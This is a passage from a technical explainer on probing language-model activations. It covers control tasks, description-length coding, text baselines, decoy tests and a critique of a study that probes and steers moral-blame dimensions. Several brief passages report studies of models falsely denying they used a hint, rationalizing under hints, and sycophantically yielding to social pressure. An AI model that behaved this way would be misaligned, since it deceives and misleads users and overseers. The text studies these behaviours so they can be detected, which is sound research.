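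Pimentel and colleagues note an awkward consequence of the same argument. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, one could in principle reconstruct a sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. For the freezer story, a perfect probe would measure how far the text determines the verdict, and it would give the same result whether the model had judged Marta or merely stored the words. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research should focus on how easily a probe can extract the information, but admit that they do not know how to define this ease rigorously.

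Their alternative to the control task keeps the real labels and changes the input. A control function strips the context from a word's activation, leaving only a fixed vector for the word, and the "gain" is the extra information in the full activation. They tested multilingual BERT on parts of speech in 11 languages, using deep nonlinear probes. BERT gave more information than fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in only five languages, and by less than 9% in each. Several estimated gains were negative, although true gains cannot be, because stripping away context can only remove information. These estimates were negative because the probes had limited data and could not extract everything from BERT's activations. The results therefore depended on how easily the probes could extract information, although the measure was meant to be independent of this.

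Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original question with the same mathematics. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, is

H(T) − I(T; R) + KL,

where KL is the divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. A low error can come from an informative activation or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely. Suppose that H(T) is one bit and the error is 0.6 bits. The activation might hold 0.5 bits of information, with a divergence of 0.1, or it might hold 0.9 bits, with a divergence of 0.5. The error alone does not show which, so the distinction is a real one.

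Zhu and Rudzicz also argue, less convincingly, that selectivity and gain are equivalent ways of choosing a probe. Their proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. But a control task gives each name a fixed random verdict, so an activation that contains the name also determines the verdict, and control tasks depend on this link. Their experiments also show little agreement. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical rankings. They describe this as high agreement because each criterion correlated about as weakly with itself when they switched between accuracy and cross-entropy. With correlations this low, the two criteria would often favour different probes.

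Pimentel and colleagues make two narrower objections that matter more for judgements. One is that selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a language involves memory, as when a child learns words. This objection is weak for names, because remembering that people called Marta tend to get the blame is not part of judging them. It is stronger for words such as "cruel", whose link with wrongdoing is part of their meaning, so low selectivity on such words would not show that the probe had failed to detect the judgement.

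The other objection is that random tags are unnaturally simple. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, while in English it can be either. Likewise, the random verdict for Marta is the same in all her stories, though a model might blame her in some and not in others. The shuffle within names avoids this problem by keeping the real mixture of verdicts for each name.

### Counting the bits

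Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that includes the effort of extracting a label. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because predictable labels take fewer bits to send. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.32 bits at 80%. Bob also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to convey it.

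In their online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of labels without any prediction, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | its activations, probe trained on all earlier blocks),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and K the number of classes. A label that a probe can learn from a few examples gives a short code, and one that it has to memorise string by string gives a long code. Voita and Titov also used a second method, which counts the bits needed for the probe's weights directly, and the two agreed.

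They repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 in the table is the word vectors before ELMo adds context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

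On layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags are 5.6 points apart, while the code for random tags is more than five times as long as the code for real tags. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the real tags still have the shorter code. Voita and Titov report that code length also changes much less than accuracy with the size of the probe, so researchers need not search for a selective probe.

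An online code for the invented stories could transmit them in blocks of whole settings, so that every block after the first tests the probe on settings it has not been trained on. The figures below are also invented.

| Settings in the block | Stories | Real verdicts, bits per story | Random verdict per name, bits per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
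| 6 | 240 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Total for all stories | 480 | 352 bits | 396 bits |

By the last block, the probe predicts both kinds of label equally well, so comparing only the final scores would show no difference. The totals differ because the probe learned something useful about the real verdicts from the first 40 stories but needed many more stories to learn the 20 names. Sending the labels without a probe would take 480 bits.

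With so few stories, the order of the settings can change the totals, so researchers should average over several orders. They also need a suitable penalty from the start, chosen using only the blocks already sent, because a probe trained on 40 stories with 4,096 entries each can easily become overconfident. If it gives a story's correct label a probability of 5%, that story alone adds 4.3 bits to the total.

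## Text-only baselines and swapped words

A control task shows whether a probe could memorise names, but not how well the names predict the real verdicts. To measure that, researchers train a classifier on the text instead of the activations. They can also change a name or a word in the test stories and see whether the probe's predictions change. Both tests check for string shortcuts, which are ways to predict the right label from particular words, names or templates instead of from the judgement.

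### A lookup table for names

The simplest text-only baseline is a table that gives each name its more common verdict. Suppose that in the invented data, ten of the names have the verdict "blame" in about 70% of their stories (17 of 24) and the other ten in about 30% (7 of 24). The table is then right in 17 of 24 stories for every name, or 340 of 480 overall (about 70%), without using anything that happens in a story. Holding out settings doesn't lower this score. Each name still has 22 training stories, at least 15 of them with its usual verdict, so the table stays the same in every fold.

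Suppose two probes each classify 374 stories correctly (78%). Both beat the table by about seven points, but this lead doesn't show how much they rely on names. The 140 stories the table misclassifies are more informative.

| Correct predictions (invented) | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 340 stories where the table is right | 323 (95%) | 265 (78%) |
| 140 stories where the table is wrong | 51 (36%) | 109 (78%) |
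| All 480 stories | 374 (78%) | 374 (78%) |

Probe A's predictions mostly match the table, and its accuracy on the exceptions is below chance. Probe B is equally accurate whether or not the name suggests the correct verdict.

Every baseline must use the same folds as the probe. The classifier that recognised only settings scored 90% with random folds and about 50% on held-out settings. If researchers compared that 90% with the score of a probe tested on held-out settings, a good probe would look useless. A useless probe would look good if it were tested on random folds and the baseline on held-out settings.

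*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) followed this rule. It probed for the kind of step a model takes in its written reasoning, and compared the probes with word-based classifiers that used the same labels, class balancing and split by question. The probes did better overall in all three models, but the word-based classifiers did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, because models write such steps in stock phrases.

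### Word counts, character strings and embeddings

A table of names misses every other cue, so researchers also need baselines that use the rest of the text.

| Baseline | What the classifier receives | Example of a cue it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | how often each word or word pair occurs | "careless" |
| Character n-grams | how often each short run of characters occurs | the shared part of "careless" and "carelessly", or a misspelling |
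| Sentence embedding | one vector for the whole text, from a separate neural network | "negligent", even if the training stories contained only "careless" |
| Embedding layer | the average of the probed model's starting vectors for the story's tokens | the same, but without any context |

Word-count classifiers usually weight the counts by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its basic form, the weight of a word in a story is

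count × log(N / n),

where N is the number of training stories and n is the number that contain the word. With 440 training stories, a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of 0, and a word that occurs in 44 has a weight of about 2.3 per occurrence. The vocabulary and the weights must come from the training stories alone, like the means used for standardising. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these weighted counts.

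This baseline improves with more training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled texts and 0.904 with about 5,000, so a classifier trained on 440 stories probably understates how well words can predict the label. With the full training sets, word patterns alone gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic texts and for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). They did less well on sentiment, where "bad" is criticism but "not bad" is praise. They would fail on the story about Tomas and the borrowed car, because its label depends on a combination of facts.

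A classifier trained on the embedding layer helps to separate knowledge of words from judgement of the story. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this layer as a learned lookup table that turns each token into a vector. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a probe may beat word counts only because "negligent" has a vector close to that of "careless". The embedding classifier can use this similarity too, but it has to average the vectors of the story's tokens. If every prompt ends in the same question, the final token has the same embedding in every story, so a classifier that reads only that embedding always scores 50%.

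Taking activations from a middle layer does not stop a probe from relying on wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality* found that wording most often misled the models in the same middle layers where tokens are harder to decode. It warns against assuming that activations shift smoothly from representing wording to representing meaning in deeper layers.

Sentence embeddings need a different interpretation because they come from a network that was trained on a lot of text and may represent blame. A probe that does no better than a sentence embedding may still have found the judgement. The result only means that the probed model's activations offer no advantage over another model's.

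*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the strongest baseline's accuracy from the probe's peak accuracy, and treats the probe as evidence of internal information only if the difference is positive. Its baselines include always guessing the more common class, a TF-IDF classifier, and simple features such as question length and the number of capitalised words, digits and commas. As with any peak score, researchers should choose the layer within the training folds before subtracting the baseline.

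A text-only baseline can also outperform the activations. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested whether the activations of 22 models can be used to predict how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. A TF-IDF classifier scored 78.9, more than the activations did, and combining the two lowered the score by 5.6 points. None of the 22 models improved on the words alone. After the researchers removed what the words predicted, the remaining correlation between the activation-based score and the true grade was only 0.114, and it was not significant in any model. Being able to decode the grade from the activations therefore gives little reason to think that the models have assessed the evidence.

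### Warmth, competence and demographic details

The words of a text often predict social labels fairly well, though less well than the activations do. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) probed for impressions of the person who wrote a message, using two dimensions from social psychology: warmth (the person's intentions) and competence (the ability to carry them out).

They asked each of three open models to write messages from users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They used 131 warmth traits and 104 competence traits, each alone and in every warmth-competence pair in both orders. Ten messages for each combination gave 274,830 messages per model. They then ran each message through the model that had written it and trained probes on every layer to predict whether the traits were high or low in warmth and in competence. The labels came from the traits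 in the instructions, not from the model's judgement of the messages. Four annotators compared pairs of messages, and their choices agreed reasonably well with these labels (a kappa of 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Deas and McKeown scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a class that the probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The best scores were between 75 and 90 for warmth and between 75 and 85 for competence. At most layers, the probes beat a logistic regression on word counts with a vocabulary of up to 10,000 words. That baseline scored nearly 20% higher on warmth than on competence, a much larger gap than the probes showed.

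Word counts can probably detect much of the difference between warm and cold messages, because in all three models "hello", "some" and "could" were typical of warm messages, and "why", "just" and "even" of cold ones. Competence appeared more in style, as in one message whose supposed author wrote "i dont no alot bout computors". Deas and McKeown removed part of that style when they put all text in lower case and deleted the punctuation before counting words. The probes' lead on competence may therefore be partly due to a weak baseline, and character n-grams on the unaltered text would have been a stricter one. Length was another possible cue, since messages with high warmth or competence were longer on average in every model.

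The abstract of *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* describes a harder test, which used 903 prompts written by language models. Each prompt asked for help with a decision in one of 15 high-stakes domains and mentioned a demographic detail. The probe had to classify whether the detail was incidental administrative information or was subtly made relevant to the decision. The training and test prompts came from different generators, so recognising one generator's patterns would not help.

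| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.93 |
| Word counts | 0.82 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.71 to 0.72 |

Word counts ordered 82% of pairs correctly even across generators, so the two kinds of prompt differed noticeably in vocabulary. Sentence embeddings, a more sophisticated method, did much worse. If the researchers had used them as the only baseline, the probe's lead would have been at least 0.21 instead of 0.11. Both kinds of prompt were synthetic. The paper calls its evidence preliminary and leaves open how the distinction relates to bias as people perceive it.

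### Misleading words

A text-only baseline shows what a string could contribute, but a probe can beat it and still rely on that string. To test for reliance, researchers keep the trained probe fixed and change the test texts. They can replace Marta's name with Oskar's throughout a story and leave the conduct alone. They can also write decoys, which contain a cue word without the judgement that usually goes with it:

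> Marta is reading an article about careless drivers when a storm cuts the power to the freezer.

The reverse case is a blameworthy act in pleasant words:

> Marta wishes everyone a lovely evening and switches off the freezer, knowing that the insulin is inside.

Any edit can change a few predictions, so a swap between groups of names needs to be compared with a swap within a group. Suppose that replacing names from the often-blamed group with names from the other group changes 30% of a probe's predictions, while exchanging names within a group changes 4% (both figures are invented). The difference suggests that the probe relies on how often the names are blamed and isn't merely unstable.

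In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) show how much a test with misleading words can reveal, although they don't study a social judgement. Their probes predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. They trained the probes and three text-only baselines on the same 1,600 requests.

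For the misleading test, GPT-5 wrote requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer to one of the three questions. One request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the answer needs live data, but the answer is already in the request. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the requests without seeing the intended labels and checked that each contained a misleading cue. Choo and colleagues kept the 220 that passed and finalized the set before testing. The table gives the share of requests for which all three predictions were right.

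| Classifier | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5 to 94.8% | 58.2 to 62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character n-grams | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

On ordinary requests, the probes were only 7 to 9 points more accurate than the best baseline. On misleading ones, the gap was 20 to 24 points, which is much better evidence that the probes use more than the surface wording. But the probes' own accuracy was also 30 to 34 points lower on misleading requests than on ordinary ones. Accuracy alone cannot show whether it fell because the probes rely partly on the misleading words, because the models misread the requests, or because the requests are harder.

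The results also varied between the three questions. On requests that were misleading about the need for processing, the word-count classifier was right in 44% of cases and the Llama-3.1-8B probe in 67%. With two possible answers, a score below 50% suggests that the classifier followed the misleading cue more often than not. On requests that were misleading about whether something changes, word counts scored 79% and the probe 97%. The researchers had defined the label for that question by the explicit verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user wants to book one. Under that definition, relying on the verb is correct and not a shortcut. A label for insults would likewise depend partly on words by definition.

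### Decoys at different layers

Decoys can also expose a cue that every group shares, which holding out groups cannot. In an informal study posted on an online forum, for example, the author wrote 50 pairs of prompts about a decision or a claim. In each pair, one prompt asked a neutral question and the other added social pressure, such as a teacher or a peer group endorsing the claim. Such pressure can lead to sycophancy, in which a model agrees with people regardless of the merits. The author trained probes on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, two very small open models, to tell the two versions apart.

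The probe on the output of GPT-2's first layer (layer 0), which already includes some context, reached an average accuracy of 0.92 when nine clusters of topics were held out in turn. But it also classified as pressure 84% of decoys that mentioned the same authority without any endorsement, such as "I have an uncle who became a doctor". It had probably learned to detect the authority or a word such as "said", which works equally well for prompts about school, farming or health.

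The probes at layers 7 and 8 had the highest accuracy on held-out topics, 0.96, and the author considers them the most trustworthy because they also did better on the decoys. None of the decoys contains pressure, so a probe that detected only pressure should have classified few of them as pressure. From layer 7 upwards, the probes classified 46 to 54% of them that way. Chance is therefore the wrong standard, although the author finds these rates reassuring because they are close to it. Layers 7 and 8 still did better than layer 0. Part of the error may come from the decoys' form, since the example decoy is a plain statement and the training prompts contained questions.

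The study is too small to support a claim about sycophancy. It has 50 pairs written by one person, each result comes from a single run, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions, and GPT-2 often repeated "I'm not sure". The contrast at layer 0 is still a useful warning that a probe can do well on every held-out topic but still fail on decoys.

### A shortcut in the probe or in the model

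Suppose that replacing "Marta" with "Oskar" changes a probe's prediction from "blame" to "no blame". The probe has made an error if the label is a fact in the text, such as whether the character knew about the insulin. But if the label is the model's verdict, the probe may be correct, because the model's verdict may also change with the name.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that does follow names. Laya answers a question about a text by choosing among options, each with a short name and a one-sentence description. For a customer's message, the options might be departments, each described by what it handles. Khan and colleagues moved every name to another option's description in 951 synthetic questions, then counted how often Laya chose the option with the right name and how often it chose the one with the right description.

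| Version of Laya | Correct with original names | Follows the name after the swap | Follows the description after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 69.9% | 52.7% | 29.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.4% | 58.8% | 33.1% |
| Fine-tuned with randomised names | 87.5% | 10.9% | 82.0% |

The two fine-tuned versions have almost the same accuracy on ordinary questions, though one mostly follows names and the other mostly follows descriptions. Probing for the name doesn't distinguish them either, because a linear probe could identify an option's name with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0 onwards in all five versions that Khan and colleagues probed. A probe could also pick out the option with the right description, with an AUROC of up to 0.91, in the fine-tuned version that usually chose a different option.

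To find out which information the model used, Khan and colleagues blocked attention from the marker token that the model uses to compute each option's score. In the ordinary fine-tuned version, they blocked attention to the option's name in four of the 28 layers. On a sample of 320 questions, the share of answers that followed the name fell from 66.9% to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at about 90%. In the version with randomised names, blocking attention to the descriptions in the same layers raised this share from 11.2% to 55.9%. That model still processed the names, but the descriptions normally had more influence on its answers.

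The model followed the name in 51.6% of swapped questions after training on extra copies with neutral names, such as letters, but in 6.8% after training on copies whose names contradicted the descriptions. A probe's training set may likewise need stories in which the usual cue points to the wrong answer, not just stories without the cue. The study tested one small model on synthetic questions, so it does not show how often larger models rely on names.

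After each word swap in the invented stories, researchers therefore have to ask the model for a new verdict and compare it with the probe's new prediction.

| After the name changes | Probe's prediction stays the same | Probe's prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's verdict stays the same | neither follows the name | the probe takes a shortcut |
| Model's verdict changes | the probe misses part of what the model does | the model takes a shortcut, and the probe may be faithful |

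The last case is uncertain because the probe and the model could each pick up the name separately. Their agreement is more convincing if both change on the same stories and in the same direction.

A result about bias can be hard to interpret without new verdicts. Deas and McKeown applied their probes to pairs of texts with the same content in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. The probes rated the African American Language versions as clearly less competent and slightly less warm, and Deas and McKeown conclude that the models hold more negative impressions of them. But the probes had learned competence from messages in which low competence often went with informal spelling, so the bias could also come from the probes. In a separate analysis of real user prompts, all three models hedged more when the probes predicted lower competence. This links the probes' predictions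 to the models' behavior, but it does not test whether the models respond differently to the two versions of a text.

### Three questions about a string

The control task, the text-only baseline and the swap each test something different, so none can replace the others. The table shows them for names, but they work the same way for cue words and templates.

| Question | Test | For names in the invented stories |
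|---|---|---|
| Could the probe use the string? | Control task and selectivity | Give each name a random verdict and see how well the probe learns it |
| Would the string suffice? | Text-only baseline on the same folds | Predict each name's usual verdict from a lookup table |
| Does the prediction follow the string? | Swaps and decoys | Exchange names in the test stories, ask the model for new verdicts, and compare both changes |

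## A study of blame and responsibility, step by step

Yu and colleagues used many of these methods in one study. They asked whether a model's activations encode five considerations that people weigh when they judge responsibility and blame, and whether changing the activations along the probes' directions changes the model's answers. They held out whole event settings to test the probes, but their controls do not rule out every simpler explanation.

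### The stories and the five dimensions

Some of the stories follow 11 templates drawn from psychological research. The templates cover eight types of event: traffic accidents, food allergies, company mishaps, drownings, laboratory accidents, family incidents, shootings and military strikes. Each of these stories has two or three characters and ends in harm. In one, a general orders an artillery strike on one of two abandoned buildings and leaves the choice to a platoon leader. Workers are cleaning inside one of the buildings. The platoon leader and the soldier under him know this, but the general does not. The platoon leader picks that building, and the strike injures the workers.

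There are two questions about each character, one on how far he should be held responsible and one on how far he should be blamed. The possible answers are "high", "medium", "low" and "no". Each character also has a yes-or-no label on up to five dimensions, and the probes have to predict these labels.

| Dimension | What "yes" means | Questions with a label | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | He performed the action deliberately | 7,639 | 71% |
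| Voluntariness | He acted freely, not under orders or pressure | 4,112 | 69% |
| Foreknowledge | He knew what could happen or should have foreseen it | 7,639 | 52% |
| Controllability | He had the practical means to prevent the harm | 7,639 | 62% |
| Obligation | He had a duty to prevent the harm | 5,153 | 53% |

In the template stories, the writers set these labels by design. In the artillery story, foreknowledge is "no" for the general and "yes" for the other two.

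The other stories come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. A language model rewrote the posts as short third-person stories, and human annotators labelled one character in each story on the five dimensions. All stories exist in both Chinese and English.

Two psychology experts independently answered all 8,800 questions about responsibility and blame, and agreed on 86.8% of them. The researchers kept only those 7,639 questions, of which 4,776 are about template stories and 2,863 about Reddit stories. The questions they kept therefore probably lean towards clear cases.

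### Fitting the probes and holding out events

The researchers probed five open models. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the experts', averaged over four ways of prompting. Random guessing among the four answers would match 25% of the time.

| Model | Layers | Match on responsibility | Match on blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 28 | 29% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 14% | 16% |
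| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 38% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 48% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 48% | 42% |

For the probing, the researchers had each model reason step by step before answering. At every layer, they took the activation from which the model predicts the answer word. They fitted a logistic regression for each dimension and layer, with an L2 penalty and balanced class weights. They trained separate probes for each language, so the Chinese translation of an English test story was never in the training data. They also trained separate probes for the template and Reddit stories.

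For the template stories, they used eight folds, each holding out one type of event. Company stories, for example, have versions about colleagues, an intern and his supervisor, and a boss who gives an order. All three versions are in the same fold, so a probe tested on company stories has seen none in training.

Some of the event types are still similar to each other. In both the shooting and the military stories, a superior gives an order to fire and someone gets hurt. When one type is the test set, the other stays in the training data. Holding out all the stories about a chain of command together would be a stricter test.

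The Reddit stories share no templates, and the researchers split them into ten random folds. Each story has two questions about the same character, with the same dimension labels. If a probe learned from both kinds of question, a random split could put one of a story's questions in the training set and the other in the test set. Keeping both questions in the same fold would prevent this.

### How well the probes did

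Intention and obligation were the easiest to decode, with balanced accuracy approaching 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models. Foreknowledge was harder, especially in the two smallest models, and the results for voluntariness and controllability varied more across models. Accuracy rose from the early to the middle layers and often peaked before the final one. Scores were similar for responsibility and blame questions, as expected, since the dimension labels are the same for both.

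The published plots pool the held-out predictions from both languages and both sets of stories, which gives large folds more weight than small ones. Company stories supply 26% of the template questions and family stories only 2%. Pooling also mixes a test on new event types with an easier test on random folds. If both sets of stories have the same balance of classes, a pooled score of 75% could mean 75% on each, or 66% on the template stories and 90% on the Reddit stories. Separate plots, with a score for each event type, would distinguish these cases. Training on the template stories and testing on the Reddit stories would be a harder test, because the two sets differ in plot and style.

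### Before and after the reasoning

Because each model reasons before it answers, a probe at the answer position may recover only what the model has just written. Yu and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. Balanced accuracy averaged 73.8% there and 71.1% at the answer position. Average accuracy was higher at the last prompt token for four of the five models. The exception was Qwen3-8B, for which voluntariness, foreknowledge and controllability were easier to decode at the answer position.

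The reasoning therefore can't be the only source of the information. But the averages cover all layers, including early ones where scores are low, so they don't compare the best probe at each position. They also don't show that probes at the two positions rely on the same information, since a probe at the answer position could still get much of its score from the words of the reasoning.

Other studies suggest that this matters. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested whether probes detect when a model falsely denies having followed a hint. Keeping the reasoning in the text raised every probe's score. However, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 98 to 100% of the deceptive cases and 60 to 74% of the honest ones, so some of the gain may have come from these mentions. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision whether to intervene beat a word-based classifier modestly before the reasoning and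 by much more after it. The paper concludes that the model forms additional decision information while it reasons. But the classifier was given only the prompt, so the probes may have gained from the words in the reasoning. The text baseline used by Yu and colleagues has the same limitation.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) offer a better comparison in *Catching rationalization in the act*, a study of motivated reasoning. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one answer, then trained nonlinear probes to detect whether the hint had changed the model's choice. They used only cases where the written reasoning did not mention the hint. As a baseline, they gave another language model, GPT-5-nano, the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and probes applied after the reasoning did better, though by a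 smaller margin for Llama-3.1-8B.

The filter would be hard to copy for blame, because an explanation of who deserves blame will usually mention who knew what. The text reader would be easier to copy, since researchers could give a classifier the story, the question and the model's reasoning, and have it predict each dimension. A probe at the answer position would have to beat that classifier before its score could count as evidence that it detects anything beyond the written text.

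### Shuffled labels, 64 dimensions and character strings

Yu and colleagues ran three controls with the same folds and the same kind of classifier. In the shuffled-label control, they permuted the training labels but not the test labels. Accuracy stayed near 50% in all five models, which rules out class balance and the fitting procedure as explanations for the real scores, but not shortcuts through words or roles.

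The second control multiplies each activation by a random matrix that reduces it to 64 numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves a probe with 65 adjustable numbers instead of 4,097. The full probes generally did better, so the compression lost some useful information. A good score after compression would show that a probe does not need thousands of weights to predict the label. But the random matrix mixes all the entries of the activation, including whatever they contain about names, roles and wording, so a probe can take the same shortcuts before and after compression. As the researchers note, this control is not a chance baseline.

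The text baseline is a classifier trained on sequences of three to five characters in the scenario's text. The probes beat it at most layers in Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen models, but not in every model and layer. Where they did not, the scenario's wording predicted the dimension at least as well as the activations did.

Even where the probes scored higher than the baseline, the comparison favoured them. The baseline received the scenario but apparently not the question that names the character, so it must make the same prediction for the general, the platoon leader and the soldier. If it predicts "yes" for foreknowledge, it is right about two of them and wrong about the general, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50% for the story. Predicting "no" also gives 50%, and the same is true of any story whose characters differ on a dimension. A probe can beat this baseline by identifying the character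 in the question and using a few words near his name. For a fairer baseline, researchers could replace that character's name with a tag such as "TARGET" throughout the story and count word pairs, so that "TARGET knows" becomes a cue.

The character's role may be an even better cue. In every template, role determines both obligation and voluntariness. An intern's supervisor has a duty to prevent harm in every version of the story, so a probe that detects supervisors would predict obligation as well as one that detects the duty itself, and supervisors appear in both the company and the laboratory stories. Shuffling the labels within each role cannot separate the two explanations, because all characters in a role have the same label. Separating them requires new stories, such as one in which the supervisor is on leave and a deputy has taken over his duties. The Reddit stories could also help,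 since their annotators labelled each character individually, which is another reason to report their scores separately.

The study did not include a control task with a random label for each name. This gap matters less than the one about roles, because the researchers drew the names at random for each template story, so it should be hard to predict the label from the name alone. A control task with random labels for roles such as "supervisor" and "subordinate" would be more useful.

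### Steering the answers

To find out whether the dimensions affect the answers, the researchers turned each probe's weights into a steering direction. A probe for intention may partly detect foreknowledge, for example, so they first subtracted the part of its weights that the other dimensions' probes could account for:

v = w − W(WᵀW + γI)⁻¹Wᵀw.

Here w is the weight vector of the probe in question, the columns of W are the weight vectors of the other probes, I is the identity matrix and γ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. They scaled v to length 1 and added or subtracted 8v at the answer position, in one layer at a time. The model then produced one token, and they took the most probable of the four answers.

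The researchers expected adding a direction to raise the answer and subtracting it to lower the answer. A question counted as a success only if every possible change went the right way, as in these invented cases:

| Original answer | After adding | After subtracting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | low | not tested | yes |
| medium | high | low | yes |
| medium | high | medium | no |
| high | not tested | high | no |

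They made the same comparison with the answers after steering in a random direction, and again with the answers after steering in a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. A setting passed if significantly more than half of the questions were successes in each of the three comparisons (p < 0.01).

Five models, five dimensions and two types of question give 50 settings at each depth. At 60% of the model's depth, 33 settings passed, compared with six at 20% and nine at the final layer. The 33 included all 20 settings for intention and obligation, and 13 of the 30 for the other three dimensions.

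The criterion is demanding, because a direction with no effect would leave the answers unchanged and produce no successes. A setting that fails may still have a real but smaller effect. The comparison between depths is less clear because activations often grow with depth, so an edit of length 8 may be a smaller relative change in the final layer than in the middle ones. Scaling each edit to the typical activation length in its layer would test whether this explains part of the drop.

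The researchers also edited the last prompt token and let the model write its reasoning before answering. Some settings passed, particularly in the Llama models, but the effects were uneven across dimensions and layers. The dimensions were on average easier to decode at this position, yet changing them there did not reliably change the answer. The edit's effect may fade or change while the model writes its reasoning.

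The p-values treat all questions as independent, as the paper acknowledges. A story with three characters can contribute three questions to a single test, or six if the test combines both languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for such dependence made the standard error about three times as large on a reading test with several questions per passage.

Suppose a steering test has 1,000 questions. If they are independent, a success rate of about 54% is enough to pass. If they come in groups of six with a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 286 independent questions, and the rate has to be about 57%. Settings with a success rate of 80% would pass either way, but those just above half might not. The published chart shows only which settings passed, so readers can't tell how many are close to the pass threshold.

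A bootstrap that resamples whole stories would answer this. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes such a method, and Yu and colleagues used one to compare the models' answers with the experts'. Resampling the eight event types instead would be unreliable, because standard errors of this kind usually need at least about 50 groups (*GYROval*, 2026). Yu and colleagues could still report the success rate for each event type, to show whether a few types account for the result.

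### The dimensions are not the model's verdict

The probes predict facts about the characters, as labelled by the story's writers or annotators, and these labels can differ greatly from the model's verdict. Llama-3.2-1B's answers matched the experts' less often than random guesses would, and its ranking of characters by blame had a correlation of only 0.009 with theirs. The probes still decoded the dimensions better than the shuffled-label control did, and the steering tests for intention and obligation passed at 60% and 80% depth. A model can therefore encode information that people use to assign blame, and even respond to changes in it, without assigning blame as people do.

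The opposite problem arises in models whose answers do follow the dimensions. At the answer position, the activation also contains the answer the model is about to give. If a model usually answers "high" for characters with a duty and "low" for the others, a probe could predict obligation from that answer alone. Adding the probe's direction would then raise the model's rating because it pushes the model towards the word "high". The researchers removed the dimensions' overlap with each other but not with the answer.

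To check this, they could train another probe on the model's own answers and include its weights in W before steering. They could also score the obligation probe separately for each answer the model gave. If the probe still separated characters with a duty from those without one when every answer was "medium", it would be detecting more than the answer the model was about to give.

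## Testing whether the probe reads the model's own judgement

Belinkov cites *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) as an example of a probe recovering information that the model does not need. Ravichander and colleagues trained small models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. A probe on the simplest model's sentence vectors could still tell past from present with 82.2% accuracy. When the model was trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.4%. Most of the information came from the word vectors the models started with. When they used random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 60.1%.

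In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, uses the properties that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property on BERT's last layer, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

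| | Start of a phrase | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|
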